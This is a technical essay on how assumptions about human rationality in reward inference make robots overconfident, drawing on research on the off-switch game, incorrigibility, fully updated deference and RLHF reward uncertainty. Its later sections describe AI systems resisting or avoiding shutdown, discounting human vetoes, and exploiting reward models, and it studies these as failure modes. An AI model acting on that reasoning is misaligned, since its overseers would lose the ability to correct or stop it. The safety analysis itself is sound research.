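Sampling is a more common way for a hypothesis to reach zero probability. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) represents the observer's beliefs as a limited number of weighted guesses about a person's goal and plan. The algorithm periodically redraws the guesses in proportion to their weights, which tends to drop the improbable ones. With 100 independent draws, a hypothesis with probability 0.018 has a 16% chance of vanishing in a single round, and one with probability 0.000006 almost always vanishes. Later evidence alone cannot restore a hypothesis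 that has vanished, just as under strict optimality. The algorithm therefore also proposes new goals close to what the person seems to be approaching, so that a discarded goal can return.

### One lapse counted many times

So far we have treated the crossing as a single choice. Many systems instead divide behaviour into steps and multiply the steps' likelihoods, which is correct only if each step is a new decision.

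Suppose the lawn is four steps wide, and at each step the owner could turn back to the path, with 1 unit at stake. Each step has an evidence ratio of exp(β), so the product over four steps is exp(4β), the same as before. If the lawn is twelve steps wide instead, the ratio at β = 1 rises from 55 to about 163,000. But if she was reading her phone and looked up only on the far side, she made one mistake whichever lawn she crossed. If she has such a lapse on 2% of her walks, the correct ratio is about 50 for both widths. The robot overstates the evidence from the wider lawn because it treats each step as a separate mistake. The same error can occur if a designer records her position ten times as often without dividing the reward per step by ten, because each crossing then contributes ten times as much to the log odds.

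Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace the problem to the standard model's assumption that, given the current state, a person's next action is independent of her earlier ones. They describe someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A for four days. If her reward is known and fixed, the standard model still confidently predicts route B for the fifth day. If her reward were unknown, a learner using this model would count each of the four days as separate evidence, as it did with the owner's habitual crossings.

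Their alternative assumes that people choose a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, with a probability that grows exponentially with its expected return. Past actions then help predict future ones, so after four days of route A, the model predicts route A again. In the lawn example, suppose the owner chose her route on Monday and followed it for the rest of the working week without thinking. The robot has seen only one decision, which gives odds of 55 to 1 at β = 1. If it counts each day as a separate decision, it reaches odds of about 485 million to 1.

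In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together, Laidlaw and Dragan's model predicted real people's actions far better than the standard model did. The reward was known in that test. They hope the same idea will improve reward inference, but they did not test this.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested inference about goals against human judgement in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*. Participants watched an agent move through a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind doors that each needed a key. In one animation, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door before collecting the others it needs, and ends up locked out. Participants recognised the goal as soon as the door opened, although they could see that the agent would fail. The Boltzmann observer instead lowered the probability of the red gem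 and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem still reachable without a key.

This failure came from a mistaken plan, which can extend over many actions. Alanqary and colleagues compare a person who takes one step out of the house before turning back for her keys with one who walks all the way to the bus stop. The single step looks like a slip, while the long walk looks like a failure to think ahead. Their model allows for both kinds of error, and its answers correlated with participants' answers at 0.87 across sixteen animations. For animations that contained only slips, however, the Boltzmann observer, whose standard formula describes such errors, did slightly better than the fuller model.

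Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that modelling plans often strengthens the evidence, because a few purposeful steps reveal a plan and the plan reveals the goal. In one task, an agent spelled one of five possible words with lettered blocks. A quarter of the way through, their method typically gave the correct word a probability of 0.47, while two Boltzmann learners still gave it 0.20, which is chance. Some of the test behaviour came from the same planning model, which favours their method. When an agent in the maze turned back for a second key, people took this as a clear sign of which gem it was after. The Boltzmann learner kept favouring the wrong gem, because under its noise model an agent quite often undoes its last few steps for no reason. So the independence assumption can make a learner rule out goals too slowly as well as too quickly, and lowering β would have made this case worse.

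### Near-duplicate options

Listing ten versions of the path has the opposite effect to listing ten routes across the grass, and makes a crossing count for more. With one of each, a crossing at β = 1 counts 55 to 1 against the lawn hypothesis, which falls to 1.8%. If the designer's route planner instead produces ten slightly different versions of the path, all equally good for the lawn, and one route across, the owner seems to have passed up ten good options under the lawn hypothesis instead of one. The ratio rises to 462 to 1, and the lawn hypothesis falls to 0.2%.

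Economists have known about this duplicates problem since 1960. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) argues that it is worse in robotics, where the options are continuous paths through space and almost every path has others close to it.

Bobu and colleagues showed online participants a map with an obstacle and equally short routes around it. When there was one route on each side, 47.5% of participants chose left. A second group saw one route on the left and three on the right, and 41% chose left. Based on the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would do so. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which divides the weight of each route by the number of similar routes around it, predicted 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, so the true figure may lie between the two predictions, but it is clearly above 23%.

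The Boltzmann learner infers too little from a demonstration surrounded by many similar routes and too much from an isolated one. In one simulation, two demonstrations passed close to an obstacle in a region crowded with similar routes, while the others lay in a sparse region. The learner practically ignored those two demonstrations and became confident that the demonstrator wanted to avoid the obstacle. This was correct, but only by luck, because the learner would have been just as confident of the opposite if those two had been the isolated ones.

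A test with a real robot arm gave mixed results. An arm with seven joints has too many possible motions to list, so the learner compares each demonstration with a random sample of them. Bobu and colleagues measured how much the learner's conclusions changed from one sample to another. For a single demonstration of keeping a coffee mug away from a laptop, their model's conclusions changed less than the Boltzmann model's with samples of up to 100 motions, and the difference vanished with larger samples. When they pooled the demonstrations of all twelve participants, the Boltzmann model's conclusions changed less. They suspect that a few isolated demonstrations dominated the Boltzmann model's conclusions every time. If so, agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that the learner has weighed the demonstrations correctly.

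### Whether Bayes' rule requires this

A large update is correct if the human model is right. If 1,000 garden owners choose as the Boltzmann model with β = 1 describes, and half of them want to spare the lawn, then on a given day about 491 of the owners who prefer the shortcut will cross, and so will about 9 of those who would rather spare the grass. About 1.8% of the 500 crossings are therefore mistakes, so a robot that gives the lawn hypothesis a probability of 1.8% after seeing a crossing is calibrated. A robot that kept the probability at 27% out of caution would discard information.

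*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) goes further and shows that a robot with the right model can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. In the paper's driving simulation, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares about speed, so watching her reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake if she cares about speed and stays in line if she doesn't. An observer who knows how short-sighted she is can infer her preference from what she does.

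In the same study, Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism, and had a learner treat them all as Boltzmann-rational. The resulting posteriors could be worse than the prior, in which case the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour. However, in many cases a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

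The measure in that study was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the posterior gives to the true reward. By this measure, even occasional mistakes by lawn-sparing owners can make learning from a crossing worse than ignoring it. Assume that half of all owners want to spare the grass, and that the other half prefer the shortcut and always take it. Averaged over crossings, a robot with β = 1 has a higher log loss than one that ignores the crossing if lawn-sparing owners cross on more than about 20% of their walks. For β = 3, the threshold is about 6%.

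In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove two theorems about how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward. The first shows that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can lead the learner to a badly wrong reward, whatever the data set. To prove this, they construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the observed actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. The second shows that if the choice probabilities respond smoothly enough to changes in the reward, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Their experiments with simulated and real people mostly agree with the second theorem.

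The reassurance doesn't extend to a single crossing, though. The second theorem is about best-fitting estimates rather than posteriors, and it averages over all the data sets a person might produce and all the situations she meets. One lapse by a normally careful owner has little effect on that average. Suppose she crosses by mistake on 5% of her walks and the robot assumes β = 3. The theorem measures model error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is only 0.4 here. But when she does cross, the assumed model understates the probability of that crossing by a factor of about 8,000.

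## What a system stops doing once a hypothesis is gone

Later evidence can restore the lawn hypothesis if the owner goes back to using the path. Until then, the robot uses its current probabilities to decide how to act and whether to ask her first. If it drives over the grass on the afternoon after her one careless crossing, correcting its beliefs a week later will not undo the damage.

### What a question is worth

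Suppose 4 units are at stake and the robot, starting from even odds, has seen one crossing. It now leans toward driving across the lawn, but it could first ask the owner whether she minds, and she would answer truthfully. If she prefers the shortcut, her answer changes nothing. If she wants to spare the grass, the robot takes the path instead and saves 4 units. The expected value of asking is therefore 4 units times the probability of the lawn hypothesis.

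| Assumed β | Probability of the lawn hypothesis | Value of a truthful answer | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.84 bits |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.07 | 0.13 bits |
| 3 | 0.000006 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 bits |

If a question carries a penalty of 0.1 units because it interrupts her, only the robot with β = 0.25 asks. Asking is worthwhile only if the lawn hypothesis has a probability above 2.5%, and a single crossing lowers the probability below that at any β above about 0.92. At β = 3, the damage to the grass would have to exceed 16,000 units to justify the question.

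Each robot computes these values from its own human model, but the question's actual value to the owner depends on how often people like her slip. If they slip on 27% of their walks, the robots with β = 1 and β = 3 save 0.1 units by staying silent but lose 1.08 on average. If they slip on 2%, the question is worth only 0.08, less than the 0.1 saved, so silence is the right choice.

### How confidence reduces later evidence

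A system that chooses its own questions usually picks the one with the highest expected information gain, the one whose answer should change its probabilities most. Suppose each robot can ask only one question today and is also 95% sure that parcels go on the porch, not in the shed. A truthful answer about the parcels would provide an expected 0.29 bits of information. The robot with β = 0.25 asks about the lawn, while the other two ask about the parcels, even if a misplaced parcel hardly matters. Information gain doesn't account for harm, so a system that has nearly eliminated a cautious hypothesis asks about trivial uncertainties first.

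The assumed β also affects which kind of feedback a system requests. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people choose very noisily, and that demonstrations become the more informative of the two as people become more rational. A robot that overestimates how well someone demonstrates a task will therefore keep requesting demonstrations and infer too much from them.

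The robot's actions can also distort the evidence. Once its wheels have ruined the lawn, the owner has no grass left to protect and may start walking across. A robot that does not model this change counts each new crossing as support for the shortcut hypothesis.

### The off-switch game

The value of asking also determines whether a system has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a human and a robot that aims to do what is best for her but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can carry out its plan immediately without consulting her, or switch itself off, which scores 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. The plan is worth U to her, a number she knows but the robot does not.

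Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0)  and  E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)

The left-hand amount is what the robot gains over switching itself off, and the right-hand amount is the harm it avoids compared with acting at once. In the lawn example, if "off" means taking the path, driving across is worth +4 or −4. The smaller amount is 4 times the probability of the lawn hypothesis, which equals the value of the question. The theorem holds for all three robots, but at β = 3 the incentive to wait is only 0.00002 units. The game has no penalty for waiting, and almost any penalty would outweigh an incentive that small.

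The theorem also needs a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They therefore extend the analysis to people who make mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

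Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the plan proceed, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decision tracks U. The right-hand term is what her interventions would cost if they were random. (Their β measures error, so 0 means perfect rationality, the reverse of the convention here.)

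### Two effects of assuming rationality

The condition is simpler in the lawn example, which has two hypotheses and symmetrical stakes. Once the robot leans towards driving across, waiting is better only if the lawn hypothesis is more probable than a wrong decision by the owner. If the robot expects her to decide wrongly 1% of the time, then after one crossing, waiting is worth 1.04 units more than driving across at β = 0.25 and 0.03 more at β = 1. At β = 3 it is worth 0.04 units less, so the robot expects to do better if she has no chance to refuse.

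Many designers would use a single β for everything the owner does, including her veto. Assuming high rationality then makes the robot trust her veto more, but it also removes the robot's uncertainty sooner. The table gives the advantage of waiting over the best alternative, starting from even odds.

| Crossings seen | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
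| 2 | −0.60 | −0.07 | −0.00002 |

Before any crossing, a higher β strengthens the case for waiting, because her decision is more reliable and the robot has learned nothing yet. After one crossing, β makes no difference to that case. A veto would count exactly as much as the crossing did, so it would return the robot to even odds and leave it with no preference between the routes. After two crossings, a single veto can no longer change which route the robot prefers.

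The robot with β = 0.25 then has the strongest reason to bypass her, because it expects her to stop a good plan 27% of the time. Lowering β for everything she does keeps the robot from ruling out the lawn hypothesis too early, but it also makes the robot trust her vetoes less. Using a separate β for vetoes avoids this problem. It is often realistic too, because telling a robot to stop takes more deliberation than wandering across the grass.

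*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can lead an AI assistant to act without asking. In its example, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. It believes the booking's value to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking and obeying her answer has an expected value of 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, that value falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

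Neth distinguishes obeying from learning. At ε = 2%, an assistant that could hear its owner's answer and still choose freely would lose nothing by asking, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Ignoring her answer may be reasonable if the assistant's prior is good. Neth objects that the off-switch game was supposed to make a system safe without requiring designers to get its prior right, and that a good prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a reward function. Premature collapse strengthens this objection, because even if the robot starts with a sensible prior, an overconfident human model can leave it with a bad one by the time the owner objects.

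In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Making it less certain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

Later versions of the game relax other assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds, under several models of bounded rationality, that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that uncertainty may not be enough when the robot and the human have different information, even if the human is perfectly rational. If the robot has detected a fallen branch on the path that the owner hasn't seen, it may discount her veto as uninformed.

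### When the reward model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) removes the assumption that the truth is among the robot's hypotheses. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only she knows which. The risky action is therefore slightly better than the safe one if θ = 0, but worth −50 if θ = 1.

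In 10% of cases, a programming mistake flips a sign, so the robot computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which exceeds 1 for either value of θ. The robot takes the risky action whatever she recommends, and learning that θ = 1 only raises its estimate of the reward. The harmful combination occurs 5% of the time and lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, her expected value from the game is negative whatever she does.

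A shutdown button does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The robot is still uncertain about θ and treats the human's command as evidence, but no answer to its question would make it stop. If programmers hard-code obedience to the button, she can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. She then gets 1 when the reward function is correct and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.9.

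The hard-coded shutdown button fails if the robot can avoid the state in which the human can press it, because the faulty reward function makes the detour worthwhile. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down, so it produces nothing. A reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing works if the detour yields slightly less reward than the direct route, but not if it yields slightly more.

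He also examines a proposal in which the robot obeys for a trial period and acts independently only if its model has predicted the human's choices well. If the robot's software confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one, the robot predicts the human's choices perfectly during the trial and then does harm indefinitely.

Carey studies errors in the reward function, whereas premature collapse begins with the human model. The result can be much the same. Carey notes that an erroneous prior causes similar failures, and a posterior that has wrongly eliminated the lawn hypothesis is the prior for the robot's next decision. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not supply one.

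### Fully updated deference

Even if the human model is correct and the robot learns at the right pace, its uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, and so does its reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as the reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours building systems that are uncertain about human preferences.

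The argument starts with an AI that gives equal probability to three utility functions. It begins to pursue one of them, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that one of the other two must be correct. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 5 out of 10 under either, but if the AI shuts down, the humans will pursue the correct one and score 7. The AI therefore lets the programmers shut it down.

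But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that function more effectively than they could, scoring perhaps 9. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

Making the uncertainty permanent does not solve the problem. The AI defers to humans only because it believes their behaviour depends on the correct utility function, and if that is true, it can learn the function by watching them. If no observation could show which function is correct, the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and act as though it had a single fixed goal.

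Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that this is harmful only if the AI learns the wrong thing. If the true reward is in the hypothesis space and the human model is right, a fully informed AI that refuses to shut down is usually making the right choice by the human's own standards. They see the remaining danger as misspecification, which threatens any method that learns values. I think this reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up the hope that uncertainty would protect people from errors in the prior or the human model. In the example of the owner who crosses only when the path floods, the robot stops asking when a question would help most.

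The postponement is still useful. Suppose people take the route they like less on 27% of their walks, and the owner prefers the shortcut but is too busy to answer questions. With the correct β of 0.25, asking remains worth the penalty of 0.1 until she has crossed four more times than she has used the path, which takes about nine walks on average. At that point the robot would be wrong about 1.8% of such owners. With β = 1, asking stops being worthwhile after a single crossing, and the robot would be wrong about 27% of them.

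### Reward uncertainty in language-model training

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a system which cannot learn more about the reward can replace its probabilities with the average reward and behave the same. At β = 0.25, driving across the lawn has an average value of 1.85. A robot that cannot ask questions should treat this plan the same as one that is certain to be worth 1.85. If the robot can ask, and asking lowers the value by 0.1 units, the question brings a net gain of 0.98 in the lawn case and no gain in the certain one. A robot that stores only the average cannot tell these cases apart.

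Most language-model training keeps only such a point estimate. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and developers then train the language model to score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model that fits the annotators' choices well can still fail because training shifts the language model towards answers unlike those the annotators compared. The resulting reward hacking can produce repetitive or overly long answers that score well but that people dislike.

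Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores. Their pessimistic reward for an answer is

−k log E[exp(−r/k)]

where the average runs over the possible scores r. The number k sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original language model, and it has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient. For a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2k. A very large k gives the plain average, and as k approaches 0 the formula gives the lowest possible score.

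Suppose developers train ten reward models. All ten give answer A a score of 0.5, while eight give answer B a score of 1 and two give it −1. B has the higher average, 0.6, so a system that keeps only the average chooses B. With k = 1, the pessimistic reward is 0.5 for A and 0.18 for B. Like the lawn hypothesis, the two models that score B at −1 can prevent a harmful choice as long as they keep some weight.

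This protection depends on the reward models actually disagreeing where the reward is in doubt. Hahami and colleagues offer theory without experiments, and they stress that the uncertainty must be calibrated. Calibration suffers because the usual training label is the same whether an annotator was 51% or 99% confident in a preference. They also cite earlier findings that groups of reward models can share the same faults. If all ten models learned from the same comparisons under the same overconfident model of human rationality, they may agree on a mistake, and pessimism will not correct it.

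Researchers nevertheless report that pessimism helped in several experiments. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it when selecting among finished answers, not during training. A small language model writes N answers to a problem, and the system normally returns the one with the highest reward score. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A bad prediction suggests that an answer is unusual, so they subtract a penalty from its score. On grade-school maths problems with N = 512, accuracy was 81.1% with the penalty and 71.5% without it.

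The penalty without the reward score reached 80.3%. On harder reasoning tasks outside the penalty's training domain, it scored 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the penalty and reward model combined and 1.7% for the reward model alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unusual answers. Avoiding them can stop a system from exploiting a faulty score, but it does not preserve competing accounts of what people want.

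Other work builds the caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that after pessimistic fine-tuning, language models did better when trained without the usual penalty for departing from the original model than with it. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, add uncertainty to the Bradley-Terry model and report less over-optimisation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that earlier methods modelled uncertainty about preferences while learning the reward, then discarded it when training the system to act. Keeping that uncertainty reduced reward hacking by 93.6% in grid worlds, which are far simpler than language tasks.

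A pessimistic system holds back when it is uncertain, whereas the system in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) asks for help. Its reward model handles the pairs of answers on which it is confident, and a stronger, more expensive language model judges the rest. This worked better than sending randomly chosen pairs to the judge at the same cost. But if the reward model is confident and wrong about a pair, that pair never reaches the judge, just as the robot with β = 3 never asks about the lawn.

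*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same concern about AI judges that are supposed to seek further guidance when they need it. Training a judge directly on the target judgements with a suitable scoring rule encourages calibrated uncertainty, but a judge adapted from a general-purpose language model isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. Researchers have tried teaching these models to state their uncertainty in words, checking whether their answers stay consistent when the input changes slightly, and reading uncertainty from their internal activations.

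## Setting the rationality coefficient from calibration data

After one crossing, the garden robot asked about the lawn if it assumed β = 0.25, but not if it assumed β = 1. Designers usually leave β at 1 or set it by hand, often with the same value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues propose measuring it in a calibration phase before the system starts learning what the person wants.

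### Fitting β to a known reward

A choice depends both on what a person wants and on how carefully she chooses. Calibration removes the first unknown by telling her what to want. The designer gives her a reward function r′, for instance as points on a screen, and asks her to act so as to score well. The system records what she picks and which options she had. It then selects the β that makes her recorded choices most probable:

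β̂ = argmax Σ [β r′(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β r′(c))]

The outer sum is over the questions, the inner sum is over the options in each question, and cᵢ is her answer to question i. At the best-fitting β, her expected total score under the model equals her actual total score. The designer fits β separately for each kind of feedback, because steering a robot with a joystick may be much harder than choosing between two pictures of routes.

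Suppose the owner plays a game in which one route is always worth 4 points more than the other, and she picks the worse route in 1 of 20 rounds. Her 5% error rate gives β̂ = ln(19)/4, or about 0.74. If the robot starts from even odds and sees her cross the real lawn once, with 4 units at stake, it assigns the lawn hypothesis a probability of 5%. In this simple case, calibration lets the robot use an error rate counted from her choices instead of an assumed one.

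The method fails if the owner makes no mistakes. The likelihood then keeps rising with β, so no finite β maximizes it, and the fitted model is the strict-optimality model that eliminates hypotheses outright. An owner with a true β of 1 has a 70% chance of getting all 20 rounds right.

Harder questions make β easier to estimate because she gets some of them wrong. For two-option questions, a score difference of about 2.4/β is the most informative, and she then picks the worse option 8% of the time. Even then, 20 answers leave a standard error of about a third of β. A designer can also use the lowest β that the data allow. If she answers all 20 questions correctly, her error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That corresponds to β = 0.46, and a robot using this value gives the lawn hypothesis a probability of 14% after one crossing.

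### Results in simulation

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method in a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had one of four colours, and the reward for stepping on it depended on its colour. The system used 1,000 candidate rewards, each a list of four numbers scaled to length 1. For calibration, a simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. The system then collected five more pieces of feedback about an unknown reward, averaged the candidates weighted by their posterior probabilities, and planned a route for the average reward.

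The experiments compared three ways of setting β: fitting it to calibration data, leaving it at the default of 1, and using the correct value, as an oracle would. Regret was scaled so that 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than a random traveller. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, fitting β gave clearly lower regret than the default and about the same regret as the oracle. This held for demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands.

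The average errors in the fitted β were 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. The error for comparisons seems too small if the true β was near 1, because 20 ideal two-option questions would then leave a standard error of about 0.34. Probably either the simulated people were much noisier than that, or the error was measured differently.

In a second set of experiments, the simulated people had systematic biases. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, people with an extremal bias attended mainly to the most intense moments of a trip, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. All of them also chose with β = 1 according to their distorted values, so the default setting matched the random noise in their choices but didn't account for their bias.

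Fitting β reduced regret when learning from demonstrations with myopic or extremal bias, though often not to the level of an oracle that knew the exact bias. When people had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle (standard errors 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10). Fitting made no difference for optimism bias.

A calibrated β has to carry over to rewards not used in the calibration. The best-fitting β barely changed between rewards for myopic people, but varied much more for optimists. When the optimism was extreme, the Boltzmann model could not reproduce their behaviour well with any reward.

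A stable β and a close fit don't guarantee good performance. When people were extremely myopic, the system had both but still did worse than the oracle, because nearly all candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well. A designer who checks only whether the fitted model predicts behaviour would miss this failure.

A different kind of feedback can sometimes avoid a bias. Someone who misjudges where her actions will lead plans a bad demonstration, but she can still compare two finished trips correctly. For example, if the owner wrongly believes that the path is closed, the routes she walks will mislead the robot, but she can still tell it which of two pictured routes she prefers.

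### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six squares a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen listed how long each route spent on each colour.

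In a study of seven people and five rewards, β for each person and reward was fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four rewards. Compared with β = 1, the fitted values improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02). They made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the system chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Because the 35 trials came from only seven people, they provide less evidence than 35 independent trials would.

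A more important limit for home use is that people pursued scores on a screen during both calibration and the test. The owner may care less about points than about her lawn, or concentrate more on a short game than on a familiar walk. A β from the game would then be wrong for the garden. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one can "incept" a reward into someone's head, and note that a similar approach has worked in a driving simulator but may be difficult elsewhere.

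### Whether to err towards a low β

If no good estimate of β is available, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing too low rather than too high, because underestimates hardly raised regret in their simulations.

The use of regret as the measure partly explains this asymmetry. A system that underestimates β spreads its probability over many candidate rewards, so their average has smaller values than any one of them, but often similar proportions. Shrinking every reward by the same factor leaves the best route unchanged, so the lost confidence hardly affects regret. Underestimating β did increase the squared error in the reward values. Regret on a fixed task also doesn't measure whether a robot would ask before acting, which the lawn robot does with β = 0.25 but not with β = 3.

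Log loss does depend on confidence, because it penalises a posterior for giving the true reward a low probability. The table shows the average loss in bits after the robot has seen one choice, with 4 units at stake and two hypotheses that were equally likely beforehand. A robot that ignores the choice has a loss of 1 bit.

| Assumed β | Owner who errs on 1.8% of walks (true β = 1) | Owner who errs on 27% (true β = 0.25) |
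|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 4.66 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 15.5 |

Underestimating β never does worse than ignoring the choice, because at most it wastes the information, whereas overestimating β can do worse than ignoring the choice. But a moderate overestimate can still do less harm than a large underestimate, as in the careful owner's column, where β = 3 does better than β = 0.25. A low β therefore protects against the worst outcomes but wastes information when the person is careful.

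The theoretical argument for the advice is weaker. According to Propositions 2 and 3, a high β makes the system more confident and penalises the true reward after a mistake. Proposition 1 is meant to show that a low β does no harm if the person never errs, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the system assumes. But the proof equates the reward that maximises exp(β r(c)) with the one that maximises the probability of the choice c, which ignores the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. That sum also depends on the reward. The conference version by Ghosal and colleagues contains the same proof.

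The proposition fails once the sum is restored. Suppose the owner prefers the shortcut by only 0.1 units and never errs, so she crosses every time. At β = 1, a crossing has a probability of 52% under her true reward, but 98% under a rival hypothesis that she prefers the shortcut by 4 units. Each crossing favours the rival by 1.87 to 1, and after ten crossings the odds are about 520 to 1 against the truth. Scaling all rewards to the same length doesn't fix this. For a choice between two colours, the rewards (0.8, 0.6) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length 1, but the second makes choosing the first colour more probable.

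If a person never errs, she always picks the best of n options, and the Boltzmann model gives that option a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward. One such choice can therefore favour a wrong hypothesis over the true reward by a factor of at most n, which is 2 on the two-route lawn. An erroneous choice can do so by a factor of exp(4β) or more. On the lawn, error-free choices can mislead the robot about how strongly she prefers the shortcut, but they never favour a hypothesis that she prefers the other route.

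### When the system chooses its own questions

Underestimating β does more harm when the system chooses its own questions. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. A system that assumes a β of 1 for all three overestimates how rational her demonstrations are and underestimates how rational her comparisons are. The researchers separately varied whether the system used the correct β to choose its questions and whether it used the correct β to interpret the answers.

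Choosing questions with the correct β made a large difference in this case. Interpreting comparisons with β = 1 only makes the robot too cautious. The greater risk is that a robot choosing questions with β = 1 never asks for comparisons. Suppose a demonstration on the lawn involves four separate decisions and a comparison involves one, each with 1 unit at stake. At β = 1, the robot expects 0.48 bits of information from a demonstration and 0.16 from a comparison, so it asks for a demonstration. With the correct values of β, the demonstration provides 0.007 bits and the comparison almost exactly 1.

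In another simulation, the system assumed a β of 10 for every type of feedback, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Here the β used for interpretation mattered more. The system still mostly requested demonstrations, this person's most reliable feedback, but it then treated them as far more reliable than they were.

Giving every kind of feedback the same low β doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of question depends on how the kinds compare. At low β, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations even when a person is equally rational in both. A demonstration lets her choose among many options, most of which may reveal little about her reward, and she often picks one of those, whereas a comparison can leave them out. In a small example Ghosal and colleagues built to illustrate this, demonstrations became more informative than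 comparisons once β rose above about 1.

### With unlimited data, a wrong β may not matter

Theoretical work suggests that designers should worry less about β and more about other assumptions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyzes which errors in a human model are harmless. It defines a model as robust to an error if every learner that uses the model still learns a reward equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

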